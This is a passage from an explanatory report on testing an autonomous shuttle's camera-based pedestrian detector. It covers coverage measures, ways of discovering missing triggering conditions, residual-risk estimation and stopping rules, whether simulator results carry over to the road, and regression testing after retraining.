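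One newer approach measures coverage from the images instead of from the internal activity of the network under test. A second network learns a short list of features that describe the images, and the measure counts combinations of those features, as in pairwise testing. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. Its drawback for the shuttle is that the learned features have no names, so testers who find a gap between "feature 3" and "feature 7" can't tell from it that they need to test in the rain.

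*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, points out that measures tied to a particular network also have a practical drawback, because developers retrain networks often and each retraining changes the neurons. The autumn version of the shuttle's detector could have different neuron coverage from the spring version on identical images, while the images' coverage of sun heights and coats would stay the same.

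### Lists of triggering conditions

The developer can also list the triggering conditions it knows about and count how many the tests have included. Unlike the eight factors, each condition is on the list because somebody suspects that it causes problems.

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build a list of triggering conditions for a robot that detects obstacles by lidar. The team started from the scene factors in an annex to ISO 21448 and a taxonomy from the British standards body, and arranged the conditions as a tree. "Environmental conditions" branches into weather, weather into snow, and snow into light, medium and heavy. Experts then discuss how each condition might affect the sensors, the software and the brakes. In the first round, the team added only one condition at a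 time to an otherwise clear, dry scene, because this makes it easier to see what caused a hazard. This also leaves out every combination of conditions, and a list of 40 conditions contains 780 pairs.

The coverage figure depends on how detailed the list of conditions is. Suppose the shuttle's list has four entries (low sun, black clothing, rain and fog) and the testers have tried all of them. Coverage is 100 per cent. The developer then splits rain and fog into light, medium and heavy, and the list grows to eight entries. If the testers tried only light rain and light fog, the same tests now cover four of the eight, or 50 per cent.

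However detailed a list of conditions is, covering it provides no evidence about conditions that are not on it. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) propose a way to look for those missing conditions. Experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the shuttle, arrows might run from the height of the sun and the colour of clothing to a missed pedestrian. Recorded data then supply the probabilities. If the detector missed 20 of 4,000 pedestrians in pale clothes under a high sun, the estimated probability of a miss in those conditions is 0.5 per cent.

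The method then tests for results that are improbable according to the diagram. Suppose the data used to estimate the probabilities contain 10,000 encounters, and only 100 of them had a result at least as improbable as the miss with a probability of 0.5 per cent. Another such miss then has a p-value of about 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. The method marks any result with a p-value below 5 per cent, and flags a scene when more than 5 per cent of its results are marked.

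In a new recording, the detector misses three of ten pedestrians in pale clothes under a high sun. That is well over 5 per cent, so the method flags the recording and experts watch it. They notice that all three misses came just after the shuttle left the shadow of the railway bridge, so they add "just left the shade" to the diagram, label the data for it and repeat the test. If the method then flags fewer scenes, the diagram was probably missing something, and the new condition may be what it lacked.

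Adee and colleagues tried the method on a car with four lidars on its roof, so their results concern lidar rather than cameras. In their diagram, the experts linked missed vehicles to occlusion (how much of the vehicle other objects hide), truncation, reflections, weather, road condition and light. The test flagged 3.7 per cent of scenes on average, few enough for people to review. In the batch chosen for review of missed vehicles, the experts could suggest a new condition for 33 scenes but not for the other 29.

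Traffic density came up in 20 of the 33. Adding it to the diagram reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25 per cent for missed vehicles and about 50 per cent for occlusion, and the experts accepted it. Adding whether other vehicles were parked or moving increased the number by 29 per cent, so they rejected it. They could not reach a conclusion about city driving as a condition, because the data contained 863 points from urban roads and 199,645 from highways.

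*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) gives the probability of missing a largely hidden vehicle in one area near the car. The probability was 0.79 when read directly from the data and 0.95 after an adjustment for traffic density. If the developer had set a limit of 0.8, the area would have passed only because the experts had left out traffic density.

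The method can show that a list of conditions is incomplete, but not that it is complete. It can't reveal a condition that never occurs in the recordings, such as the mirror, and it can fail to reveal one that is always present. If every recording came through the same smeared windscreen, the extra misses would look normal because the estimated probabilities would already include them. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram may remain incomplete after many rounds, and that traffic density itself might stand in for an unidentified third condition. Adee adds that the choice of values also matters, since recording the light only as "day" can give a different result from recording its intensity.

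### From high coverage to few failures

Suppose the shuttle's detector has passed tests covering all 448 pairs of values. The developer can conclude that few failures remain only if the pairwise assumption holds, the eight factors are the ones that matter for camera-based detection, and the detector behaves the same way throughout each cell, which is the set of scenes with the same values for all eight factors.

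The detector's trouble with pale clothes just after the railway bridge violates the assumption about factors, because time since leaving the shade isn't one of the eight. The testers ran every scene on an open stretch of road, so they could test pale clothes with every sun height, kind of weather and background, and the detector would still pass.

If someone adds time since leaving the shade as a ninth factor with four values, the number of pairs of values to cover rises from 448 to 576. The old tests all have the same value of the new factor, so they cover only 32 of the 128 new pairs, and their coverage drops from 100 to 83 per cent. Any coverage figure could fall in this way when someone thinks of another factor. The number of kinds of failure that remain unseen has to be estimated separately.

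The assumption about cells does not hold for Bernhard's detector, which missed the slow pedestrian only while the sun was within about a degree above the horizon. If one of the four values for the sun is "0 to 10 degrees", a test with the sun at 6 degrees covers that cell and passes. A single test at a random height in the cell has a 10 per cent chance of falling within that one-degree band, and ten such tests have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Dividing the sun's height into 40 values would make the cells narrow enough, but it would raise the number of pairs from 448 to 1,456, and testers would not know in advance that the sun's height was the factor to divide.

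Smaller cells may not solve the problem for deliberately altered images. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) looked at the small cells defined by measures of a network's internal activity. Its preliminary results suggest that images altered to fool a network are spread throughout these cells, while natural images occupy very few of them. If so, one natural image that passes would be poor evidence about other images in the same cell.

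Whole driving systems show similar irregularities. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that coverage criteria assume a system that completes a manoeuvre from one state would also complete it from every state along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested violated this assumption and a related one, that passing a difficult test implies passing easier ones. They did not test camera perception separately, but the shuttle could have the same problem. If its tracker follows a pedestrian from 15 metres away, it may still be tracking her at 10 metres, yet take too long to detect her if she first appears at 10.

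With repeated tests of each pair of values, the developer could measure how often the detector fails instead of assuming that it behaves the same way in every scene with that pair. By the zero-failure bound, the developer would need to test 299 random scenes with a given pair, without a failure, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector fails in less than 1 per cent of such scenes. Any two factors have 16 pairs of values, and each scene contains only one of them, so the developer would need at least 4,784 scenes instead of 30. The result would still hold only for the mixture of people, streets and reflections in those scenes.

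A gap in coverage is easier to interpret than a high score. If no test combines heavy rain with street lighting, the developer has no direct evidence about wet nights on the loop. It can run those tests, or keep the shuttle in the depot on such nights until it has run them.

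## Diminishing returns and the decision to stop testing

Running 4,784 scenes instead of 30 takes more time and money, and the shuttle's developer has to stop at some point. The developer may be tempted to stop when the testers hardly find anything new. In their first week they report nine new kinds of failure, then five, three and one, and in the fifth week none. Failures are of the same kind if one fix would cure them all, as with the failure regions described earlier. A discovery curve plots the running total of kinds found against the amount of testing, and this one rises steeply and then flattens at 18.

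Testers may find fewer new failures because the detector has few left, as the developer would like to conclude, or because they have run out of ideas, especially as people tend to try their best ideas first. A great many failures may also remain, each so rare that another month of testing would probably not hit any of them.

### Three detectors with the same curve

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, give a formula for the expected discovery curve. They studied fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of random inputs to a piece of software to make it crash, but the formula holds for any tests that draw inputs independently from a fixed distribution. If failure kind *i* turns up in a test with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of kinds found after *n* tests is

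*S*(*n*) = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*n*] + [1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*n*] + …

with one term for each kind. Each term is the chance that at least one of the *n* tests has hit that kind.

Suppose we test three versions of the shuttle's detector with the same scene generator. All three have 30 kinds of failure that each occur in one scene in 500. The nearly finished detector has no other kinds. The blind-spot detector has 50 more, all in scenes the generator never produces because nobody thought to include things such as mirrors and railway bridges. The rare-failure detector has 10,000 more, each of which occurs in one scene in 100 million.

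| Scenes tested | Kinds found: nearly finished | Kinds found: blind-spot | Kinds found: rare-failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 2,000 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| 4,000 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.4 |

Nobody could tell these curves apart using data from a single campaign. Yet after the developer repairs the 30 common kinds, the detectors fail at very different rates in service. If each of the 50 blind spots occurs in one in 100,000 real encounters, the blind-spot detector fails once in 2,000 encounters. The fleet of 20 shuttles has 400 encounters a day, so it would have a failure every five days. If the 10,000 rare kinds are as common on the loop as in the generator, the rare-failure detector fails once in 10,000 encounters, or every 25 days.

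More scenes from the same generator will not expose a blind spot. A fresh team or a different search method might, and if it soon finds several new kinds of failure, the first team had run out of ideas. If it finds nothing, the developer still needs a large random sample of ordinary encounters to distinguish the nearly finished detector from the rare-failure one. The fleet would have 30,000 such encounters in 75 days, and in that many the rare-failure detector has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once.

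Repeated failures are also informative, although they take longer to collect. In 300,000 encounters, the blind-spot detector would fail about 150 times, with the same 50 kinds of failure recurring. The rare-failure detector would fail about 30 times, almost always in a new way.

### Heavy tails

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer, argues that real traffic resembles the rare-failure case. Koopman (2018) supposes that a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and that its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the testers see each kind about ten times and with luck can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the testers see only about 1 per cent of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles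 to only 1.01 million.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare events are so numerous that together they still matter. According to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the vehicle and fixing the failures that occur. The vehicle would also need to detect when it meets something new.

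In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, the discovery curve would climb in an almost straight line, with a new kind every million miles, because testers would have found only a small fraction of the kinds. A developer who saw that curve would know there was a problem. The curve becomes misleading when the system also has common failures, as the rare-failure detector does. Testers find these early, which makes the first part of the curve so steep that the later part looks flat. Plotting only the discoveries made after the first 2,000 scenes, on their own scale, makes a slow, steady climb easier to see.

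It is not yet known how heavy the tail is for pedestrian detection. Koopman put a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and his figures are assumptions chosen to show the effect. A shuttle on one four-kilometre loop at 25 km/h also meets less variety than a robotaxi in a large city. But Koopman's example shows that a developer can't predict how much repairs will help from the overall rate of surprises alone, and also needs to know how many kinds of surprise make up that rate.

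### What the next discovery costs

Böhme and Falk measured how quickly the computing needed to make new discoveries grows. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time in total. Twice as many machines found the same known bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. The researchers simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times by 2, 4, 8 and so on. This assumes that work can be split among machines without loss, so the result applies equally to running one machine for longer.

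For the shuttle, this pattern might mean finding three new kinds of failure between 1,000 and 2,000 scenes, three more by 4,000 and another three by 8,000. The last three took four times as many scenes to find as the first three. This happens when there are equally many kinds of failure at each level of rarity, such as one in 2,000 scenes and one in 4,000, because each doubling of the number of scenes can reveal the next level.

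Under this pattern, the number of scenes needed grows exponentially with the number of kinds of failure found, but each doubling of the scenes tested also halves the chance that the next scene shows a new kind, from about 1 in 920 after 4,000 scenes to 1 in 1,850 after 8,000. The failures that take the most scenes to find are then the ones that matter least in use, provided that the generator's scenes resemble those on the loop and the rare failures are no more harmful than the others. With a heavy tail, there are more kinds of rare failure than of common ones, and the developer tests the additional scenes without getting that reduction in risk.

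The pattern may not continue either. Böhme and Falk noticed an unexpected rise in coverage on one of their programs, libxml2, and extended the run to three months. The discoveries followed one line for a while and then another with a different slope, so a developer who had extrapolated from the first phase would have been wrong about the second.

### Estimating the chance of something new

The number of failures seen exactly once gives a better guide to what remains than the shape of the curve. The method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If *n* independent tests have revealed *f*₁ kinds exactly once each, the Good-Turing estimate is

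chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 independently generated scenes. The estimated chance that the next scene reveals a new kind is then 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent, so finding one would take about 830 more scenes on average.

To see why this works, pick any of the 10,000 scenes and pretend that it came last. It would have revealed a new kind only if it contained one of the 12 failures that appear nowhere else. So 12 of the 10,000 possible last scenes would have been discoveries, and the next scene comes from the same generator as those. (If a scene can show several new kinds at once, the count needs a correction, described below.)

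The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the method on a simplified simulation of the codebreakers' task, in which each message has a three-letter key and some keys are more common than others. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would have a new key was 40.1 per cent. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 per cent had a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

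Fuzzing researchers call this chance the residual risk. The term covers only the probability that the next test exposes a new failure, so it excludes the risk from known failures that the developer hasn't repaired. The probability also applies to scenes drawn from the generator, not to scenes a vehicle meets on the road. For the blind-spot detector, the estimate after 4,000 scenes would correctly be close to zero, because the generator has almost no chance of producing anything new.

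A developer who knows how often each scene occurs on the loop can weight the 12 failures as in importance sampling. If all 12 occurred in low sun, and the generator draws low sun 50 times too often, the estimate falls from 0.12 to 0.0024 per cent. Weighting the failures has the same weakness as importance sampling, since the count will probably miss a failure that the generator almost never draws.

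Twelve is also a small count, so the true chance could easily be half the estimate or nearly twice it. If no kind of failure has been seen exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is not credible, and the zero-failure bound is safer. If a developer fixes the list of known kinds beforehand and then finds no new kind in 10,000 consecutive scenes, the chance of a new kind is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

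A related question is whether the testers have seen every type of scenario, including those that caused no failure. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer et al., 2019) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of cereal someone must buy to complete a set of cards. If there were 20 equally common types of pedestrian encounter, the shuttle would need 72 encounters on average to meet them all. But if one type occurs only once in 10,000 encounters, the shuttle would need about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting that type alone. Even meeting every type wouldn't show that the detector works, because one encounter with a person pushing a pushchair is weak evidence that it would detect others.

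### A better estimate for ordinary programs

The Good-Turing estimate requires some discoveries to count, but testers of ordinary software often have no bugs to count. They can instead count the blocks of code that each run reaches. If every run that finds a new bug also reaches new code, the chance of reaching new code is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that this use of Good-Turing greatly overestimates the chance of a discovery, because one run can reach many new blocks together. In their example, four blocks have appeared exactly once after 99 runs, so the estimate is 4 per cent. The 100th run then enters a long, rarely used part of the program, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to an impossible 1,021 per cent. Their estimator instead counts the runs that contain at least one block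 seen exactly once. There are three such runs, so the estimate is 3 per cent.

Lee and Böhme tested their estimator and the Good-Turing estimator on eight real programs, fuzzing each program for 24 hours, 20 times over. They then checked each estimate by doing the same number of runs again and counting how many reached something new. The median error of their estimator was about one-fifth of Good-Turing's, although the gain varied from a factor of 50 on one program to almost nothing on another. They presented the work at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026.

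The choice of estimator can change when testing stops. In tests of the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. A tester who wanted to stop at that threshold would have stopped after 7.2 minutes using the new estimator and after almost six hours using Good-Turing. However, when used to estimate the chance of finding a new bug, even the new estimator was about 40 to 350 times too high in the four programs where the team could check.

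The shuttle's developer can't copy the method directly, because nearly every image runs the same code. The developer has to count failures rather than active neurons. The experiments on neuron coverage give no reason to think that every new failure comes with a newly active neuron, so counting active neurons would not provide an upper limit.

Correcting for kinds that appear together is still useful. If three of the 12 kinds seen once appeared in the same foggy scene, the developer should count ten scenes instead of 12 kinds, which lowers the estimate from 0.12 to 0.10 per cent.

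### When the search learns

All these estimates assume that every test comes from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers break this assumption by design. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make further inputs, much as evolutionary search makes new scenes from the worst ones found so far. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer accumulates these inputs, so estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the chance that the next input exposes an error. An engineer who stops testing when such an estimate reaches the permitted level may have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

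A hypothetical test campaign for a shuttle shows how this can happen. The first 9,000 scenes are random, and two kinds of failure appear once each. The testers then learn that sudden changes of light cause trouble, and the last 1,000 scenes reveal ten more kinds, once each. The pooled estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. But about 1 per cent of scenes now reveal a new kind of failure, and including the 9,000 earlier scenes lowers the estimate.

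The estimate can also be too high. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues note in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that adaptive bias can push estimates in either direction. If a search gets stuck on one weakness, as Bernhard's did with the sun just above the horizon, its real chance of finding something new drops, but the failures it found earlier keep the estimate high.

The available corrections are rough. Lee and Böhme tested two earlier ones on greybox fuzzing. One, which uses only the blocks seen once since the search last changed course, gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. The other typically gave estimates about 70 times too high, and their own improvement on it about 30 times too high, though estimates that are too high at least lead people to keep testing.

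For the shuttle, a simpler approach is to estimate how many failures are left using only a separate batch of independently drawn scenes. The developer can then use the learning search only to find failures.

### What retraining does to the curve

To count how often each kind of failure occurs, the developer must also leave it unrepaired for a while. If the developer repaired the nearly finished detector after every discovery, all 30 kinds would have appeared exactly once after 4,000 scenes, and the Good-Turing estimate would be 30/4,000, or 0.75 per cent, although almost nothing was left to find.

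The Shape of Code (2023), a blog on software engineering data, points out that current fuzzing studies leave the faults they find in place, whereas earlier researchers fixed them. Leaving them in place wastes computer time on repeats. For instance, eight fuzzers run on a program called JasPer found 77 distinct faults in total and kept hitting the same ones. But the repeats are needed to tell common failures from rare ones, so the developer should freeze one version of the detector until the failures have been counted.

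Retraining restarts the count, because it can change the detector's output on any image. A post that appears alongside Safe Autonomy's *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) makes the same point about road tests. A fix can introduce a new fault, so a developer who relies on field testing alone has to start testing over after each fix. The shuttle's autumn version needs its own discovery curve, because adding its two new failures to the spring version's 30 would produce a flat line that describes neither detector.

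Suppose the first 1,000 scenes reveal 26 kinds of failure in the spring version and only four in the autumn version. The autumn version may be better at detecting pedestrians, or it may have learned to recognise the style of the tests, such as the way the simulator draws fog or the walk of the one animated figure that appears in every scene. The Redwood team had a similar suspicion about its retrained text classifier.

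The developer can check whether the improvement extends beyond the first simulator by running both versions in a second one, with different figures and different fog, whose images were not used in the retraining. If the spring version shows 24 kinds of failure there and the autumn version shows 5, the improvement does extend beyond the first simulator. If the autumn version shows 20, retraining mostly fitted it to the first simulator. The autumn version's result alone would not show whether retraining helped, because the second simulator might be harder than the first.

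Retraining may also fail to fix the problem it targets. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behavior is particularly hard to remove from systems trained as a single network from camera to steering, but calls this speculation.

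### Rules for stopping

A budget rule sets the amount of testing beforehand, say 200 hours or 10,000 scenes. It is easy to check, and it prevents the developer from stopping early because the results look good. But the amount does not depend on what the testers find. If they are still reporting three new kinds of failure a week when the budget runs out, the developer should say so and not describe the search as complete.

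A discovery-rate rule stops the search when new findings become scarce. For fuzzing, Liyanage and colleagues mention a threshold of ten new branches (places where a program can go either way) per 15 minutes. They also try to predict when a fuzzing campaign will reach its threshold. Their method shuffles the data within short stretches of the campaign, where the search has changed little, and fits a trend to the resulting estimates. On four of five programs, its error was at most a tenth of the standard method's.

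For the shuttle, the rule might be to stop after 50 hours without a new kind of failure, but chance alone could produce such a gap. If testers still find a new kind every 25 hours on average, each gap between discoveries has a 14 per cent chance of lasting 50 hours or more. Over ten gaps, the chance that at least one does is 77 per cent, so the rule would probably end the search even though the discovery rate had not fallen. Unusual scenes also tend to occur together. Safe Autonomy gives the example of strangely dressed pedestrians on holidays such as Halloween, and a September without new failures would give the developer no evidence about how the shuttle handles them.

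Some researchers have proposed a rule that doesn't require choosing a threshold. The tester waits until the number of things seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. From then on, the number not yet seen should be no larger than the number seen once. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (February 2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues describe a plan to test this on real and artificial programs, but they have not yet published results. The existing proof covers only the case where everything is equally likely to turn up.

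The nearly finished detector fits that case. After about 1,000 scenes, roughly eight kinds of failure have appeared once and eight have appeared twice. Four kinds are still unseen, which is within the limit of eight. The rare-failure detector reaches the same balance between kinds seen once and kinds seen twice after almost the same number of scenes. Its limit is also eight, but more than 10,000 kinds are still unseen.

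Under a fresh-team rule, once the first team stops finding new failures, a team with a different background tests the same frozen version for a fixed number of hours. Testing stops only if the second team finds nothing new. The second team should start without the first team's list, so that the list doesn't steer their search and the overlap between the two teams' findings can be used in a capture-recapture estimate.

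| Rule | If few failures remain | If the testers have run out of ideas | If many rare failures remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Stops on schedule, perhaps later than necessary | Stops on schedule | Stops on schedule |
| Discovery rate | Stops | Stops too early | Stops, with the remaining failure rate unknown |
| Fresh team | Stops, after paying for a second search | Continues, if the new team has different ideas | Usually stops, with the remaining failure rate unknown |

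The shuttle's developer could combine all three rules by setting a written budget for each round, bringing in a new team after 50 hours without a new kind of failure, and ending the search only if that team also finds none in its allotted hours. None of the rules protects against a large number of rare failures, so the money saved by stopping should go towards a random sample of ordinary encounters. Stopping can make sense even if the detector is not yet safe, provided that another 100 hours of searching would cost more than collecting 30,000 encounters and reveal less. The shuttles would then keep collecting those encounters with a safety driver on board.

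## Whether results carry over to the road and to later software

The encounters that the shuttles record on the loop are direct evidence of how they perform there, but most adversarial results come from elsewhere. A failure may have occurred in a simulator, on a published research network, in a test of the detector without the rest of the vehicle, or on last spring's software. To use such a result as evidence about the current shuttle, the developer also has to show that the difference doesn't matter. If a failure involved all four differences, and had an independent 80 per cent chance of carrying over despite each one, it would have a 41 per cent chance of carrying over to the current shuttle.

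A pass that doesn't carry over is worse than a failure that doesn't, because it leaves a hazard that nobody is looking for, while the failure may lead the developer to make an unnecessary repair.

### From the simulator to the camera

Running the same tests in two simulators shows how much the results depend on the simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, testing PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. An evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to bring the two dangerously close. The team ran the search 40 times in each simulator and collected 400 scenes from each. In all 800, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or within half a second of hitting them. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian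 in 229 of the PreScan scenes and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenes.

Those totals suggest that the simulators agree. The team then ran each simulator's scenes in the other one.

| First result | Missed again in the other simulator | Detected in the other, still dangerous | No longer dangerous in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in PreScan (229) | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Detected in PreScan (171) | 38 | 114 | 19 |
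| Missed in Pro-SiVIC (236) | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Detected in Pro-SiVIC (164) | 0 | 64 | 100 |

Ninety per cent of the Pro-SiVIC failures recurred in PreScan, but only 34 per cent of the PreScan failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Many scenes stopped being dangerous when rerun in the other simulator because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, so part of the disagreement comes from how the simulators move them. But in 83 of the 400 PreScan scenes, the encounter stayed dangerous and PeVi's output changed.

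The apparent causes of failure also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 failures occurred with the car travelling faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and walking speed explained most failures. PeVi failed in every scene the searches produced with the car at 72 km/h or more, and this was the only conclusion that held in both simulators. That finding would not help the developer of a shuttle limited to 25 km/h.

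Borg and colleagues kept the scene simple, with a straight road and no buildings or shadows, to limit the differences between the simulators. The pedestrians still wore different clothes and swung their arms differently, and Pro-SiVIC had mountains on the horizon. The experiment can't show which differences mattered, but the team saw no reason to expect better agreement in more complex scenes.

They recommend using several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two simulators for a lane-keeping system, giving priority to failures on which they agreed. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone, but a digital twin is still a simulation. Agreement is a sensible way to decide which failures to examine first, but a developer who discarded the failures on which simulators disagreed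 would have dropped 151 of PreScan's 229 without knowing whether they would also occur with a real camera.

To find out whether simulated results carry over to the road, the developer has to restage scenes in front of the camera. MITRE did this with three printed signs, which is too few to estimate how often the results carry over. The shuttle's developer might run 10,000 random scenes in a simulator and find that the detector fails in 100 of them. It might then restage 20 of the failures and 20 of the passes on the test track, choosing both at random, and find that the detector fails in 12 of the restaged failures and 3 of the restaged passes.

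The first result suggests that about 60 of the 100 simulated failures would also occur on the track. The second is more worrying, because if 15 per cent of the 9,900 simulated passes would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 1,500 failures. With only 20 restaged passes, the 95 per cent interval for that number is about 300 to 3,800. Developers prefer to restage failures because they want to know what to repair, but restaging only failures would not have shown that the simulator missed any.

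### From published networks to products

Researchers often attack networks that anyone can download, and a commercial product may respond differently. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a larger study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, suggests that such success is uneven. It tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain products, but these successes did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

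One possible major reason is a design that the study calls spatial memorization and found to be common in commercial systems. Once the system has recognised a sign at a location, it stores that result instead of relying on a new detection in every frame. The study proposes new measures of attack success that account for this design.

Remembering signs from earlier frames can make the same detector look nearly immune to stickers that hide signs and highly vulnerable to stickers that create false ones. Suppose a sign is in view for 40 frames, and the system remembers any sign it has detected once. If a sticker hides the sign in 90 per cent of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that the system never detects the sign is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. If another sticker makes the detector report a nonexistent sign in only 10 per cent of the 40 frames, the system would accept the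 false sign in about 98.5 per cent of approaches. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figures would be less extreme.

A product can also combine the camera's results with a map of known signs, as MITRE's protected planner did. An attack on the camera may then fail even if the detector misses the sign in every frame. To tell these explanations apart, testers can cover a sign completely before the car arrives. If the car still responds to the sign, the information comes from a map or an earlier drive. Testers can also show the sign for half a second and then cover it. If the car keeps responding, but did not respond when the sign was covered from the start, it is remembering what it saw.

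Memory and maps help only in some situations. A map lacks a temporary speed limit until someone enters it, and when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans, the vehicle has no earlier detection to use. A product that resists sticker attacks on permanent signs may therefore contain a detector that performs badly in the situations where the vehicle depends on it most.

### From the detector to the vehicle

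Even an attack that works on the product's own detector may not change how the vehicle drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three established ways of hiding objects from four popular detectors, with tracking, planning and control included. It measured outcomes for the whole vehicle, such as collision rates, and identified limitations that kept these attacks from strongly affecting those outcomes. The researchers then designed a new attack around the whole driving system. A low success rate for the old attacks therefore did not prove that the vehicle was safe from better ones.

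The timing of the misses matters as well as their number. The shuttle needs about 7.4 metres to stop once it has detected someone. In a recording made at a steady 25 km/h, a pedestrian standing in its path appears in 43 frames between 15 metres and the point of contact. One sticker hides the wearer in the last 20 frames, from 7 metres inwards, by which point the shuttle would already have detected the wearer with enough room to stop. Another hides the wearer in the first 23 frames, so the shuttle would detect the wearer too late to stop. The two stickers would get almost the same score in a test of the detector, with 47 and 53 per cent of frames missed.

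With the first sticker, the real shuttle detects the person at 15 metres and stops, so it never gets close enough for the sticker to work. With the second, the shuttle first detects the person at 7 metres and hits them at nearly 7 km/h. The recording can't show this difference because the recorded vehicle keeps moving whatever the detector outputs.

A correct detection does not guarantee a safe outcome either. In the PreScan scenes that Borg and colleagues produced, the car hit the pedestrian in 396 of 400 cases, although PeVi had detected the pedestrian in 171. PeVi only warns the driver, and the simulated car did not brake.

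On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo, whose vehicles combine cameras with other sensors, recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the vehicle might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. The vehicle could therefore have passed a test that checked only whether the system detected the water.

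The sequence of events also matters. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one of two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The vehicle followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A set of separate images that each show an officer clearly would not include that moment.

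### From one version to the next

Suppose the shuttle's developer replays 10,000 recorded encounters through both versions of the detector. The spring version misses 40 pedestrians and the autumn version misses 25. The comparison encounter by encounter is more informative:

| | Autumn version detects | Autumn version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spring version detects | 9,945 | 15 |
| Spring version misses | 30 | 10 |

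Retraining repaired 30 failures and introduced 15. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time, so the evidence favours the autumn version. But if the developer reran only the 40 old failures, it would see the 30 repairs and none of the 15 new failures.

A regression test reruns old tests to check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. For a retrained network, it needs to include the tests that the old network passed, since the 15 new failures appeared there. For each old failure, it should also include variants that the developer kept out of the training data, such as the low-sun crossing with a different person on a different street. Otherwise, the detector may pass only because it has learned the original recording.

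Regression tests only repeat scenes that earlier testers designed around the weaknesses of the spring version, and the autumn version may have other weaknesses. The developer therefore also needs a new search for failures, with some testers who have not seen the old list.

| Older result | What it can do for the autumn version |
|---|---|
| Failing scenes | Check repairs and suggest nearby scenes to try |
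| Passed scenes | Reveal new failures, if the developer reruns them |
| Random recordings from the loop | Estimate the new miss rate in the same conditions, if the camera and its mounting have not changed |
| Old failure rate, or hours without a failure | Serve as a comparison only |
| Frequencies of low sun, rain and other conditions | Weight new tests, if the route and timetable have not changed |
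| Share of planted weaknesses that the testers found | Give a rough idea of the same team's detection power |
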